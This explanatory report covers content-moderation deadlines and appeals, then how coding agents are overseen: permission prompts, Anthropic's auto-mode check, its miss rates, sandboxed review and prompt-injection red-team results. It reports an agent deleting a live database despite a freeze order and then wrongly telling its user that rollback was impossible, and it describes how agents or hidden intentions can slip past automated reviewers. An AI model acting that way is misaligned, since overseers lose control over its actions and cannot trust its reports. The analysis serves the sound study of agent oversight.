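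Copies of the Christchurch attack video have circulated for years. The New York Times found more than 50 clips and links in a 24-hour search in 2022. One clip had been on Facebook since the day of the attack and had about 7,000 views, more than the original had before its removal. Christchurch material still made up 32% of the 656 links that New Zealand's investigators received in 2025, according to the Department of Internal Affairs' *92% of violent extremist content removed following DIA intervention, new report shows* (2026).

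Companies now share fingerprints more systematically through the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an industry group whose database received the 800 Christchurch versions. After an attack in Bistrița, Romania, in October 2026, members added only three distinct items in about 28 hours, according to GIFCT's *Incident Response* (2026). That could mean platforms stopped the footage before people made many versions of it. But the count excludes identical copies, and fewer people may have wanted to share this footage.

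## Takedown deadlines, mistaken removals and appeals

Moderators can err by leaving a harmful post up or by taking a lawful one down. A harmful post does harm until someone removes it, and a wrongful removal does harm until someone restores the post, which may never happen. Takedown laws set strict deadlines for removing harmful posts and much looser deadlines, if any, for restoring lawful ones.

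On large platforms, software usually acts first, removing or limiting some posts immediately, and people later review flagged cases and appeals. The oversight latency of an automatic removal is the time until a person reviews it. If the user doesn't appeal, a person will probably never review the removal.

Platforms work this way mainly because of the volume. TikTok reported about 978 million moderation decisions to the EU database for 2024, or 2.7 million a day, according to *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025), another version of the simulation study described above. If a person spent 30 seconds on each decision, TikTok would need about 2,800 people working eight hours every day. At five minutes each, it would need 28,000.

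### When each clock starts

Legal deadlines range from one hour to about a week, and some laws set no number at all.

| Law | Content | Deadline | The clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation | Terrorist content | 1 hour | The platform receives an authority's removal order |
| India's 2026 rules | Intimate images, including deepfakes | 2 hours | It receives a complaint |
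| India's 2026 rules | Anything a court or authority declares unlawful | 3 hours | It receives the order |
| US Take It Down Act | Intimate images published without consent | 48 hours | It receives a valid request |
| Germany's former NetzDG | Manifestly unlawful posts | 24 hours | It receives a complaint |
| Germany's former NetzDG | Other unlawful posts | Generally 7 days | It receives a complaint |
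| EU Digital Services Act (DSA) | Any illegal content | "Expeditiously" | It learns of the content |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/784* (2021) gives platforms one hour to comply with a removal order, but an authority must normally explain the procedure at least 12 hours before it sends a platform its first order. If an order contains obvious errors or too little information, the hour starts only once the authority has clarified it.

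The German Bundestag's *Act to Improve Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* (2017), known as NetzDG, let a platform take more than seven days if the decision depended on disputed facts, and let it ask the user to respond first. The Future of Free Speech (2023), a free-expression think tank, notes that only systematic failures to remove posts could lead to penalties. The DSA has since replaced NetzDG and sets no fixed deadlines. This gives platforms time for difficult cases but makes it harder for a victim to show that a platform was too slow.

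In India, by contrast, the Gazette of India's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026) cut the time platforms have to obey takedown orders from 36 hours to three, and the time to remove intimate images from 24 hours to two. The three-hour deadline starts when the platform receives the order, according to ThePrint's *36-hr takedown window cut to 3 hrs* (2026), and the two-hour deadline starts when it receives a complaint, according to Telecomlive's *Just two hours* (2026). The rules also cut the time for answering users' grievances from 15 days to seven, which is still 56 times as long as the three hours allowed for a government order.

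### The time before anyone complains

All these deadlines start only when someone tells the platform about the content or the platform finds it. Truong and colleagues point out that a deadline therefore can't shorten the time a post circulates undetected. eucrim's *Regulation Addressing the Dissemination of Terrorist Content Passed* explains that the EU chose one hour because it considers terrorist content most harmful in the first hours after it appears. But a removal order may arrive days after the post. In the Christchurch case, Facebook acted quickly enough to have met even the one-hour deadline, but someone had already saved a copy.

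Most platforms also reported a median response time to notices of less than 24 hours in their 2024 DSA reports. But Truong and colleagues estimate that half of the illegal content in the EU records was still online four days after posting on TikTok and 21 days after posting on Facebook. If one of those days passed between notice and removal, a one-hour deadline would shorten that time by about a quarter on TikTok and less than 5% on Facebook. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different sets of posts.

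A deadline matters more when the victim finds the post herself. Suppose a woman finds a fake nude image of herself on Facebook minutes after someone posts it, and complains at once. If the image attracts engagement at the same rate as the ordinary posts Edelson and colleagues tracked, it will have received less than half of its engagement after two hours and five-sixths after 48 hours. India's two-hour deadline would therefore protect her much better than the American 48-hour deadline.

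To remove posts before anyone complains, a platform has to search for them, usually with software. Under the EU regulation, authorities may not require automated tools or general monitoring. A platform that uses automated tools to find terrorist content must provide safeguards, in particular human oversight and verification.

### Copying a decision across millions of posts

India now requires large platforms to use software that searches for and removes posts "exactly identical" to content that an authority has already declared unlawful (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026, *What is Modi’s automated takedown law*). The rules also require "appropriate human oversight" and regular checks for accuracy and bias.

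In the first half of 2026, Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India, about 130 times as many as in the previous six months. The company attributes the increase to automatic detection of identical copies rather than to more orders. *India's Opposition Party Takes Meta's Automated Takedowns to Court* (Sinha, 2026) reports that Indian agencies sent about 298,000 web addresses to all platforms combined between March and July. Even if every address had been Meta's, the company would have restricted about 18 items per address, though the two periods only partly overlap.

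One human decision can block many copies, as with the fingerprint of the Christchurch video. If the decision is mistaken, those copies are wrongly blocked too, and the matching software can also make mistakes.

Between September 29 and November 23, Meta blocked a series of posts in India by the youth wing of the Congress party, the country's main opposition. They included a birthday greeting and a wedding invitation. In its petition to the Delhi High Court, the party says the posts had only the name or photograph of its leader, Rahul Gandhi, in common, and argues that the software must be catching much more than identical copies.

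Meta and the party could both be partly right if the software compares photographs rather than whole posts. An official might order the removal of one post containing a photo of Gandhi, and the software might then find the same photo in a harmless greeting. This is a guess, but it would help explain why Meta blocked some posts months after they appeared.

The disputed posts may be a tiny share of the total. The government says most takedowns in the past two years targeted material such as financial fraud and child sexual abuse (Surya, 2026, *Delimitation bill posts to book cover*). But even if 99.9% of Meta's restrictions were correct, about 5,400 in six months would be wrong.

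Having people check these matches would be practical. Meta restricted about 30,000 items a day. Spending one minute on each, which is enough to notice that a post is a birthday greeting, would take 500 hours, or the work of about 63 people. Uneven volumes and India's many languages would raise the number of people needed, but Meta could easily afford them.

Affected speakers need a chance to respond, as well as a decision on whether the original order was lawful. In 2015, India's Supreme Court upheld an older blocking law partly because it gave speakers that chance and required written reasons. Sinha argues that the government has since built a parallel system without those protections. A platform could hardly hold a hearing within three hours, so the government would have to hold one before it sends the order.

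### Reading appeal results

Appeals provide some evidence of how often moderators and software remove content by mistake. The EU regulation requires platforms to publish the number of complaints about removed terrorist content and their outcomes, and the DSA requires similar reports for moderation in general. However, the share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of all removals that were wrong, because users choose whether to appeal.

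Suppose a platform reverses 30% of the removals that users appeal, and its reviewers always decide correctly. The error rate among all removals still depends on how much more likely people are to appeal when the platform was wrong.

| Likelihood of an appeal after a wrong removal, compared with a correct one | Share of all removals that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 46% |
| Equally likely | 30% |
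| 5 times as likely | 8% |
| 20 times as likely | 2% |

People who have done nothing wrong do not necessarily appeal more often than people who broke the rules. Spammers may appeal every removal automatically, while an ordinary user may not bother to appeal the removal of a single comment.

Many mistakes can also go uncorrected even when the error rate is low. If a platform removes a million posts and 2% of the removals are wrong, it has taken down 20,000 lawful posts. If users appeal one in ten of those removals and every appeal succeeds, the platform restores 2,000 posts and the other 18,000 stay down.

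Out-of-court bodies add another round of selection. Under the DSA, a user can take a dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has up to 90 days to decide, and its decision doesn't bind the platform. Few people will do this over a trivial comment, so these cases are probably more serious or more doubtful than the average removal. If a body rules for the user whenever the platform sends no evidence, its reversal rate will also include cases where nobody judged the post.

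Reversal rates are also weak evidence about whether short deadlines cause mistakes. Moderators tend to decide obvious cases quickly and spend longer on difficult ones, so quick decisions could have a lower reversal rate even if hurrying made moderators less accurate. Truong and colleagues warn that tight deadlines may lower the quality of decisions. Their simulation measured the benefits of faster removal but couldn't test for this harm, because it removed only illegal messages.

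They also cite data that The Future of Free Speech collected over two weeks in the summer of 2023, while Germany's NetzDG was in force. In Germany, 99.7% of the comments that disappeared from Facebook and 98.9% of those that disappeared from YouTube were legal. In Sweden, the figure was 94.6% on both platforms. Platforms also remove legal comments that break their own rules, and users delete their own comments, so the higher German figures may not mean that the law led platforms to remove too much.

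The overall rates of disappearance are also inconclusive. On Facebook, 0.6% of comments disappeared in Germany and 0.5% in Sweden. On YouTube, the figures were 11.5% and 4.1%. German deadlines might have contributed to the YouTube gap, but so might differences in spam or in the channels the researchers chose.

A platform could measure its error rate by having experts re-examine a random sample of removals without seeing the original decision. To measure the effect of speed, it could randomly give moderators either one minute or ten to judge posts for which it knows the correct decision. The test should include lawful posts as well as harmful ones, because a rushed moderator who removed everything would make no mistakes on harmful posts alone.

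### What restoring a post gives back

A platform can reverse a wrongful removal only if it still has the post. The EU regulation requires platforms to store removed terrorist content for six months, and longer if a court or authority asks during an appeal. NetzDG required storage for ten weeks. The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) contains no such requirement, so a platform may no longer have the post to restore.

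A platform that still has a removed post can restore it, but can't bring back its original audience. Going by Edelson and colleagues' figures, if software blocks a lawful Facebook post at once and a moderator restores it two days later, the post can reach only about a sixth of the audience it would have had, unless the platform promotes it again. The author could publish the post again, but software that looks for identical copies might block the new one too.

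Even promoting a restored post again won't help much if its subject is no longer topical. Surya describes a film critic in Tamil Nadu, Prashanth Rangaswamy, who posted satire on X about a party's position on a bill before parliament. Within hours, X restricted the post at the government's request. If X restores it after the vote, it can no longer influence the debate. A digital rights group counted 24 blocking orders connected with that bill.

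Courts are usually too slow to prevent this kind of loss. In late October, Instagram blocked two videos by the legal news site LiveLaw about Supreme Court proceedings. On November 19, LiveLaw (2026) reported that the Delhi High Court had issued notice in its case, an early step in which the court asks the other side to respond. The Congress party's case concerns posts the party wants voters to see before state elections due in early 2027, but the case will not resume until January 18.

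Suspending an account does more damage than removing a post, because it also blocks everything the user would have published in the meantime. Instagram restricted the account of the political cartoonist Satish Acharya from September to October. *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* (Iyer, 2026) describes how the account of a satirical protest movement, the Cockroach Janata Party, became temporarily unavailable in India after a protest on July 20. The movement was then demanding the education minister's resignation, and Instagram was one of its main ways of organising. The minister resigned five days later, so the interruption didn't stop the campaign, but a smaller group might have lost momentum.

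A shopkeeper or performer who finds customers through an account also loses income while it is suspended. Compensation could make up for some of this, but platforms have little reason to offer it. The Take It Down Act protects them from claims over removals made in good faith, even if the image turns out to be lawful. In India, platforms don't lose their legal protection by removing content under the country's rules.

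Powerful users may get mistakes corrected sooner. Meta only briefly removed a video by India's prime minister, Narendra Modi. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of ‘safe harbour’ protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026), a parliamentary committee then warned that Meta could lose its protection from liability for users' posts unless its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, apologised. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi whose video on women's political representation disappeared, told Surya's publication that he had no way to appeal.

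European users have clearer rights, though correction still takes longer than removal. If an order comes from another member state, the user has 48 hours after learning of it to ask an authority in the platform's home country to review it. That authority then has 72 hours to decide, so a post removed within an hour may be gone for five days. The reviewing authority can cancel only orders that "seriously or manifestly" break the rules. For security reasons, the authority that issued the order can also forbid the platform to tell the user about the removal for up to six weeks, and can extend this by another six.

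For other moderation decisions, the DSA gives users at least six months to complain. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, but the DSA sets no deadline in days. Platforms may not decide these complaints by automated means alone.

### The arguments over short deadlines

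Delay can make the harm to victims of fake or stolen intimate images permanent, because no platform can take back every copy once other people have saved them. The Take It Down Act followed an October 2023 case in which students used AI tools to make explicit images of two classmates from ordinary social media photos. The victims' families asked Congress for a federal law. Techopedia's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act Gives Platforms 48 Hours to Remove Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the 48-hour removal rule on May 19, 2026.

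Leaving unlawful posts up can also suppress speech. When it proposed changes to NetzDG, the German government (2020) argued that criminal hate speech intimidates people into withdrawing from online discussion and often targets women and minorities. On this view, a platform that is slow to remove such posts protects abusers' speech and lets them drive other people away.

Critics of the Take It Down Act accept that the images do serious harm but fear that people will use the law against lawful speech. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, calls it "a weapon of mass censorship". American Action Forum's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* says that little prevents someone from making a false claim or impersonating the person in an image. A valid request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement of good faith and contact details. The platform doesn't have to ask whoever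 posted the image for a response.

The law's wording also supports the critics. Its criminal section exempts images of adults that are a matter of public concern, as well as good-faith disclosures for purposes such as medicine or court proceedings. The removal section has none of these exceptions. A platform that is unsure about an image has a strong incentive to remove it, because the platform risks a penalty if it leaves the image up and is safe from lawsuits if it removes the image in good faith.

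Whether a platform should act before it is sure depends on the cost of each error. Let *q* be the probability that a post is unlawful, *H* the harm from leaving an unlawful post up during the review, and *L* the harm from hiding a lawful one for the same time. It is better to hide the post first if

q × H > (1 − q) × L.

If leaving up a fake nude image does 19 times as much harm as briefly hiding a lawful image, the platform should hide any reported image that has more than a 5% chance of being unlawful. If blocking a lawful political post just before a vote does four times as much harm as leaving an unlawful one up, the platform should block a post only when it is more than 80% sure the post is unlawful.

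People will disagree about these numbers, but they are a good reason to set different deadlines for different content. A very short deadline is easier to defend for intimate images than for political posts, whose lawfulness often depends on facts and context. NetzDG made a similar distinction by allowing more time for posts that were not manifestly unlawful. India's three-hour rule makes no such distinction, since it covers whatever an authorised official considers unlawful under any law.

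Lawmakers could also penalise both kinds of error. The EU regulation partly does this by requiring member states to set penalties for platforms that fail to restore posts when they should. But it reserves its highest penalty, 4% of worldwide turnover, for systematic or persistent failure to meet the one-hour deadline. A platform that wants to avoid that fine will therefore still remove posts first and correct its mistakes later.

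## Coding agents that ask permission for each command

A coding agent works in a loop. To fix a failing test, it reads some files, edits one, runs the test and tries again until the test passes. It does much of this through the *shell*, a text interface that lets a program do almost anything its user can, including deleting files, installing software and sending data to other computers. A long session can involve hundreds of commands.

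Many coding agents can ask for permission before running a command. The developer sees the text of the command and approves it, refuses it, or tells the agent not to ask about similar ones again. The agent waits for an answer, however long that takes, so the review happens before the command takes effect.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask permission for each command by default. Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on most plans have started in *auto mode*, in which a second AI model decides on risky actions instead of the developer. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The company justified the change mainly with a large test of how well people use the permission prompts.

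### What developers see in a prompt

Developers find the permission prompts tiring. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee said that approval defeats the point of a fast tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time.

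Even careful reading may not help, because a command's text doesn't always reveal what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "make clean && make", which normally removes temporary files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what "clean" deletes. The paper describes two projects in which the developer would see the same prompt, but "clean" deletes only the temporary files in one and the source code and its entire history in the other.

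*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the permission prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. A few reports involved both.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

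The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic also reported that the check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that the check allowed.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
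| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the check and a tester, the two together would have stopped 943 commands. Adding the tester would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. With the invented figures from the cost model above (one error per hundred actions, at $1,000 each), this would save about 6 cents per action, less than ten seconds of a programmer's time costs.

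Testers also rarely caught the commands that the check missed. They refused only 5% of these, compared with about 15% of the commands it blocked. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. This looks like approval fatigue, but the later group may also have contained more careless testers, since people who approve everything quickly may be more likely to reach their fiftieth prompt. Fatigue explains only part of the poor result, because even early in a session the testers missed about five dangerous commands in six.

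### How far the result applies

Anthropic ran this test itself and sells the product that did well in it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that repeatedly asking people to click "OK" won't keep them safe, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. He adds that the check would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

The testers had no stake in the code. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a prompt, and knows better which commands are out of place. On the other hand, people tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated, which should have raised the testers' score.

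The prompts themselves may be partly to blame. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy* argues that effective oversight requires users to understand a system, see what it is doing and have real control over it. They observe that companies often find it easier to ask users for one more click than to show them clearly what the agent did. Users may then take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

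*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people did much better. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and errands. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

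They had several advantages over Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, each described an action in plain language, and more than one in three should have been refused. The two catch rates aren't directly comparable, because the actions also differed in kind, and some people might welcome an unrequested lounge pass. But the gap suggests that how an agent asks, and how often, greatly affects how well people review.

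Anthropic's study compares how well the tester and the check decided before a command could take effect, so it can't show whether later review would have worked better. For the cost model, it provides an estimate of *d1*, the early reviewer's catch rate, when that reviewer is a hurried person, but no estimate of *d2*, the share that a developer would catch by looking at the results an hour or a day later.

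### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code can also propose a plan for a whole task before it changes anything. In real use, people reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of the permission prompts for single actions. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

Most commands are harmless, so the 3% figure doesn't prove that developers are careless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automatic reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. The 39% figure doesn't show that people are good at spotting danger either. When a developer rejects a plan, she tells Claude what to change and it plans again, so many rejections may only mean that she wanted a different design. Neither percentage can be treated as a catch rate without knowing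 how many plans and commands deserved rejection.

Asking fewer, larger questions still has advantages. A developer who has five minutes for review can spend three seconds on each of 100 commands, or the whole five minutes on one plan. Plans also contain more of what she needs to know. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs and finds that plans and previews of file changes give users the most information, while the most common prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least.

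Reviewing a plan is a good way to notice that the agent has misunderstood the task, but someone or something still has to check the commands for harmful steps. A plan to "remove the old build files and recompile" would sound equally sensible in both of Wu and colleagues' example projects, and an agent may depart from its plan when something goes wrong. In Claude Code, a developer who approves a plan can choose whether to review each edit herself or leave the rest to auto mode.

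Reducing the number of prompts doesn't improve decisions by itself. A second group in Yan's experiment set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 in the group that approved everything, yet blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then usually said yes when the assistant asked. Assignment to the groups was not fully random, because Yan recruited some later participants only for this second group. The rules were also more abstract than a plan for a particular job, so the result is only weak evidence against plans, though it is stronger evidence against assuming that people will decide well when they get fewer prompts.

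### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, using only data from users who had agreed to let the company analyse it. An AI model graded the worst harm in each session from 0 to 10 and rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant harm on the level of deleting rows from a database that a live service depends on.

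Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm (a score of 7 or more) that the user had not explicitly asked for. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they can differ even if both modes are equally dangerous. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63 of them, and the monitoring flagged all the harmful ones. If it flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the percentages would be 6.3% and 2.4%.

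Users also chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval for dangerous work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviews Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, who switches from auto mode to checking each action himself when a session touches production systems. If many people do this, serious harm will be more common in manual sessions because there are more opportunities for it.

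Some commands run under "manual approval" without a person seeing them. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's terminal version had created rules that approve certain shell commands in advance. Many of these rules were so broad that almost any command could run without a prompt. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, and this alone could prevent some harm even if its check were no better than a person at judging commands.

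The grading adds some further doubt, because the model that graded the sessions may have missed the same kinds of harm that the check let through. The comparison is useful evidence about how the two modes turn out in practice, but only random assignment could show how much of the gap is due to auto mode.

### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most actions never reach the check. The agent may read and search files freely. It may also edit files inside the project, because developers can review those edits after they take effect, using version control, software that keeps earlier versions. Such edits are usually easy to undo. The check examines most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

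It works in two stages. The first quickly approves or flags each action, and tends to flag uncertain ones. The second reasons about the flagged actions more carefully and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions by the company's employees, while the two stages together blocked only 0.4%. The share of ordinary actions blocked matters because a check that blocked everything would have caught all of the dangerous commands in the tester study.

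The second stage also lets some dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

The check is given what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Its input leaves out the agent's explanations, which might sway it towards approval, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain instructions from an attacker. By August, Anthropic had added some facts to the input, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether an upload's destination was public.

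When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This limits how long an agent can keep trying, but a harmful action could still get through within three attempts. If each attempt at the same harmful result had an independent 11% chance of passing the check, the chance of at least one success in three would be 1 − 0.89³, or about 30%. Real attempts would resemble each other, so the actual chance should be lower.

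Returning the decision to a person is also an unreliable safeguard. In a third group in Yan's experiment, an AI model approved some actions itself and referred the rest to the participant. It correctly referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved 46% of them anyway. Anthropic's check is supposed to refuse the most dangerous category of actions, sending code or secrets to outsiders, even if the user approves. The user then has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

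### What the check misses

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the check may count this as permission to overwrite the change's history on a shared server.

Vague requests make such errors much more common. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 requests that deliberately left the target, extent or risk unclear. It let through 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because more than a third of all the changes were edits to project files, which skip the check. The check also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions it did examine and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference between their results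 and Anthropic's 17% to their harder requests. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, so the current version may do better.

A check that reads only the text of a command can miss harm hidden in another file, just as a person can. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking tool deleted or overwrote something important. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in damage. They used another company's model as the check, so the result might have been different with Anthropic's own model.

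Caper, an alternative to the built-in check, runs each command in a sealed environment, shows an AI reviewer what changed, and keeps the changes only if the reviewer approves. When Caper replaced the built-in check, with the same agent and reviewing model, the share of tasks that ended in damage fell to 6.9%. When the tool was harmless but the tasks were otherwise identical, Caper blocked only 2% of them.

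Unlike in ordinary review before effect, the reviewer doesn't have to predict what the command will do, because it has already run without changing anything outside the sealed environment. The method works only for actions that software can rehearse. Nobody can take back a real email or payment, and a malicious program might behave well until it detects that it is outside the test environment. Letting the agent see its changes afterwards and undo them worked less well, with damage in 35.3% of the tasks.

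Willison describes a similar risk. A project's instructions might tell the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the tests. That tool might secretly send the user's data to an attacker, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent that. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could cause serious harm.

### Similar designs from other companies

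OpenAI's Codex relies more on restricting what the agent can reach. It works in a *sandbox*, an environment where it can edit only certain files and has no internet access by default. A second agent reviews its requests to act outside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the second agent, which refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for 4 of those and stopped to ask the user about the other 3. With manual approval, the user would have had to answer all 720.

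The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that people have misled the reviewer, and that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent or do harm inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

According to Cursor's *Run Modes*, the coding tool runs actions on an approved list immediately, runs other shell commands in a sandbox where possible, and has an AI model review the rest. That model can allow the action, try another approach or ask the user.

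Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack two of these products by hiding malicious instructions in content the coding agents read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with automatic review. The test shows little about the checks themselves, because nearly all of Claude's good result comes from the models' own resistance. Only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against recent Claude models with no check at all.

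### Why people still review changes to production systems

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production systems. Testers in the study added almost nothing to the check, but the advice makes sense if the reviewer is more careful than they were and knows the system. For example, she may know that a database the agent mistakes for a test copy holds real customer records.

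A careful reviewer is also worth more when errors are expensive. In the cost model's example, where each error costs $1,000, a reviewer who caught half of the dangerous commands that the check missed would save about 55 cents per action. If each error cost $1 million and errors were equally common, she would save about $550 per action.

The developers Vorwerck interviewed also kept some decisions for themselves. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, lets agents write code overnight and looks at the finished work in the morning. But when Claude reviews a colleague's code for him, he reads each review before it goes out. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. These exceptions are sensible because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it. Anthropic chose to feature these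 customers, so they may be happier with auto mode than most.

A team can make similar exceptions by setting Claude Code to always ask before certain commands, even in auto mode. Developers will have fewer prompts to read if the team limits this to a few commands, such as those that change a live database. But even fresh testers missed most dangerous commands, so a short list won't be enough if the prompt still shows only a line of code. The prompt should also show what the command would change and whether anyone could undo it.

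## Agents' finished work and actions found afterwards

A developer who stops answering permission prompts can still review what the agent produces. Much of that review can safely wait for hours or days, because the code has no effect until a person accepts it.

The agent usually works on a *branch*, a set of changes kept separate from the project's main version. When it finishes, it opens a *pull request*, which shows every line it proposes to add, change or remove. Software runs the project's tests, and a person reads the changes, asks for corrections if necessary, and *merges* the branch into the main version. Because this review happens before the changes take effect, a bug in an unread pull request doesn't reach customers. Delay usually does little harm. The main exceptions are urgent fixes and branches that wait so long that other people have changed the same files.

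The same reasoning doesn't cover everything else the agent did while writing the code. If it sent an email or deleted a customer's record, that took effect immediately, so a review the next morning comes too late to prevent it. The reviewer may not even learn of it, because a pull request lists only changes to files.

Version control lets a developer *revert* a bad change after the merge, often within minutes. Reverting gets harder once other people have built on the change, and it doesn't undo what the faulty code did while it was running. If a new billing program overcharges customers for three hours, restoring the old program stops further overcharging, but the customers already overcharged still need refunds.

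### What version control cannot restore

| Mistake | What restoring the old code achieves | What else someone has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A merged bug | Stops the bug | Correct any data it wrote |
| A password or access key in public code | Removes it from the current version | Cancel the key and check whether anyone used it |
| An email or web form sent | Nothing | Ask the recipient to ignore it |
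| Database records deleted | Nothing | Restore a backup, if there is one |
| A payment made | Nothing | Get the bank or recipient to return it |

There can be very little time to fix a key leak, because criminals run software that searches public code for keys. Once someone has copied the key, deleting it from the code doesn't help, but cancelling it still prevents further use.

When an agent deletes data, the time a company has to notice and recover it depends on how long the company keeps its backups. A company that backs up its database every night and keeps each backup for 30 days has about a month. If the agent deletes everything, the company still loses half a day's new data on average. Wrong data can be harder to repair than missing data. If an agent's code writes wrong prices into a database for two weeks, the newest backups contain the wrong prices too, and restoring an older one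 would erase two weeks of orders.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software companies, wrote on X that an agent from the coding company Replit had deleted his live database after he told it to change nothing more without his permission. He had been using the agent to build an application. The deleted data included records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked.

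He recovered the records but lost the time he had spent on the problem. A rollback also discards anything added since the saved version, but he had ordered a freeze on the project, so there should have been little to lose. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion should never have been possible, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. Anyone reviewing an agent's mistake should therefore check the backups themselves. They should also make sure beforehand that the agent can't reach them. In the nine-second deletion described earlier, the backups were deleted too, so noticing the mistake at once would have helped little.

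### Do people read the code before they merge it?

Review before merging protects a project only if someone does it. Duma and colleagues, cited in *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), found no record of human review for 61.4% of agents' pull requests. By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that the share of these pull requests without review fell from over 50% to roughly 12% by February 2026, close to the steady rate of about 14% for pull requests from people.

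Review may really have improved, but the two figures also measure different things. The second study calculates a rate for each project before combining them, so that the largest projects don't dominate. The two methods can give very different results. If one project had 9,000 agent pull requests and reviewed none, and 99 others had ten each and reviewed nine, 91% of all the pull requests would go unreviewed, but the average unreviewed rate per project would be only 11%. The per-project figure is better for describing what a typical team does, and the pooled figure for estimating how much agent-written code goes unreviewed.

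A missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a developer working alone may read an agent's changes on her own computer and merge them without commenting. Some unreviewed pull requests also never enter the main version. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Hindi and colleagues in which people closed most of the rejected pull requests without commenting on specific lines.

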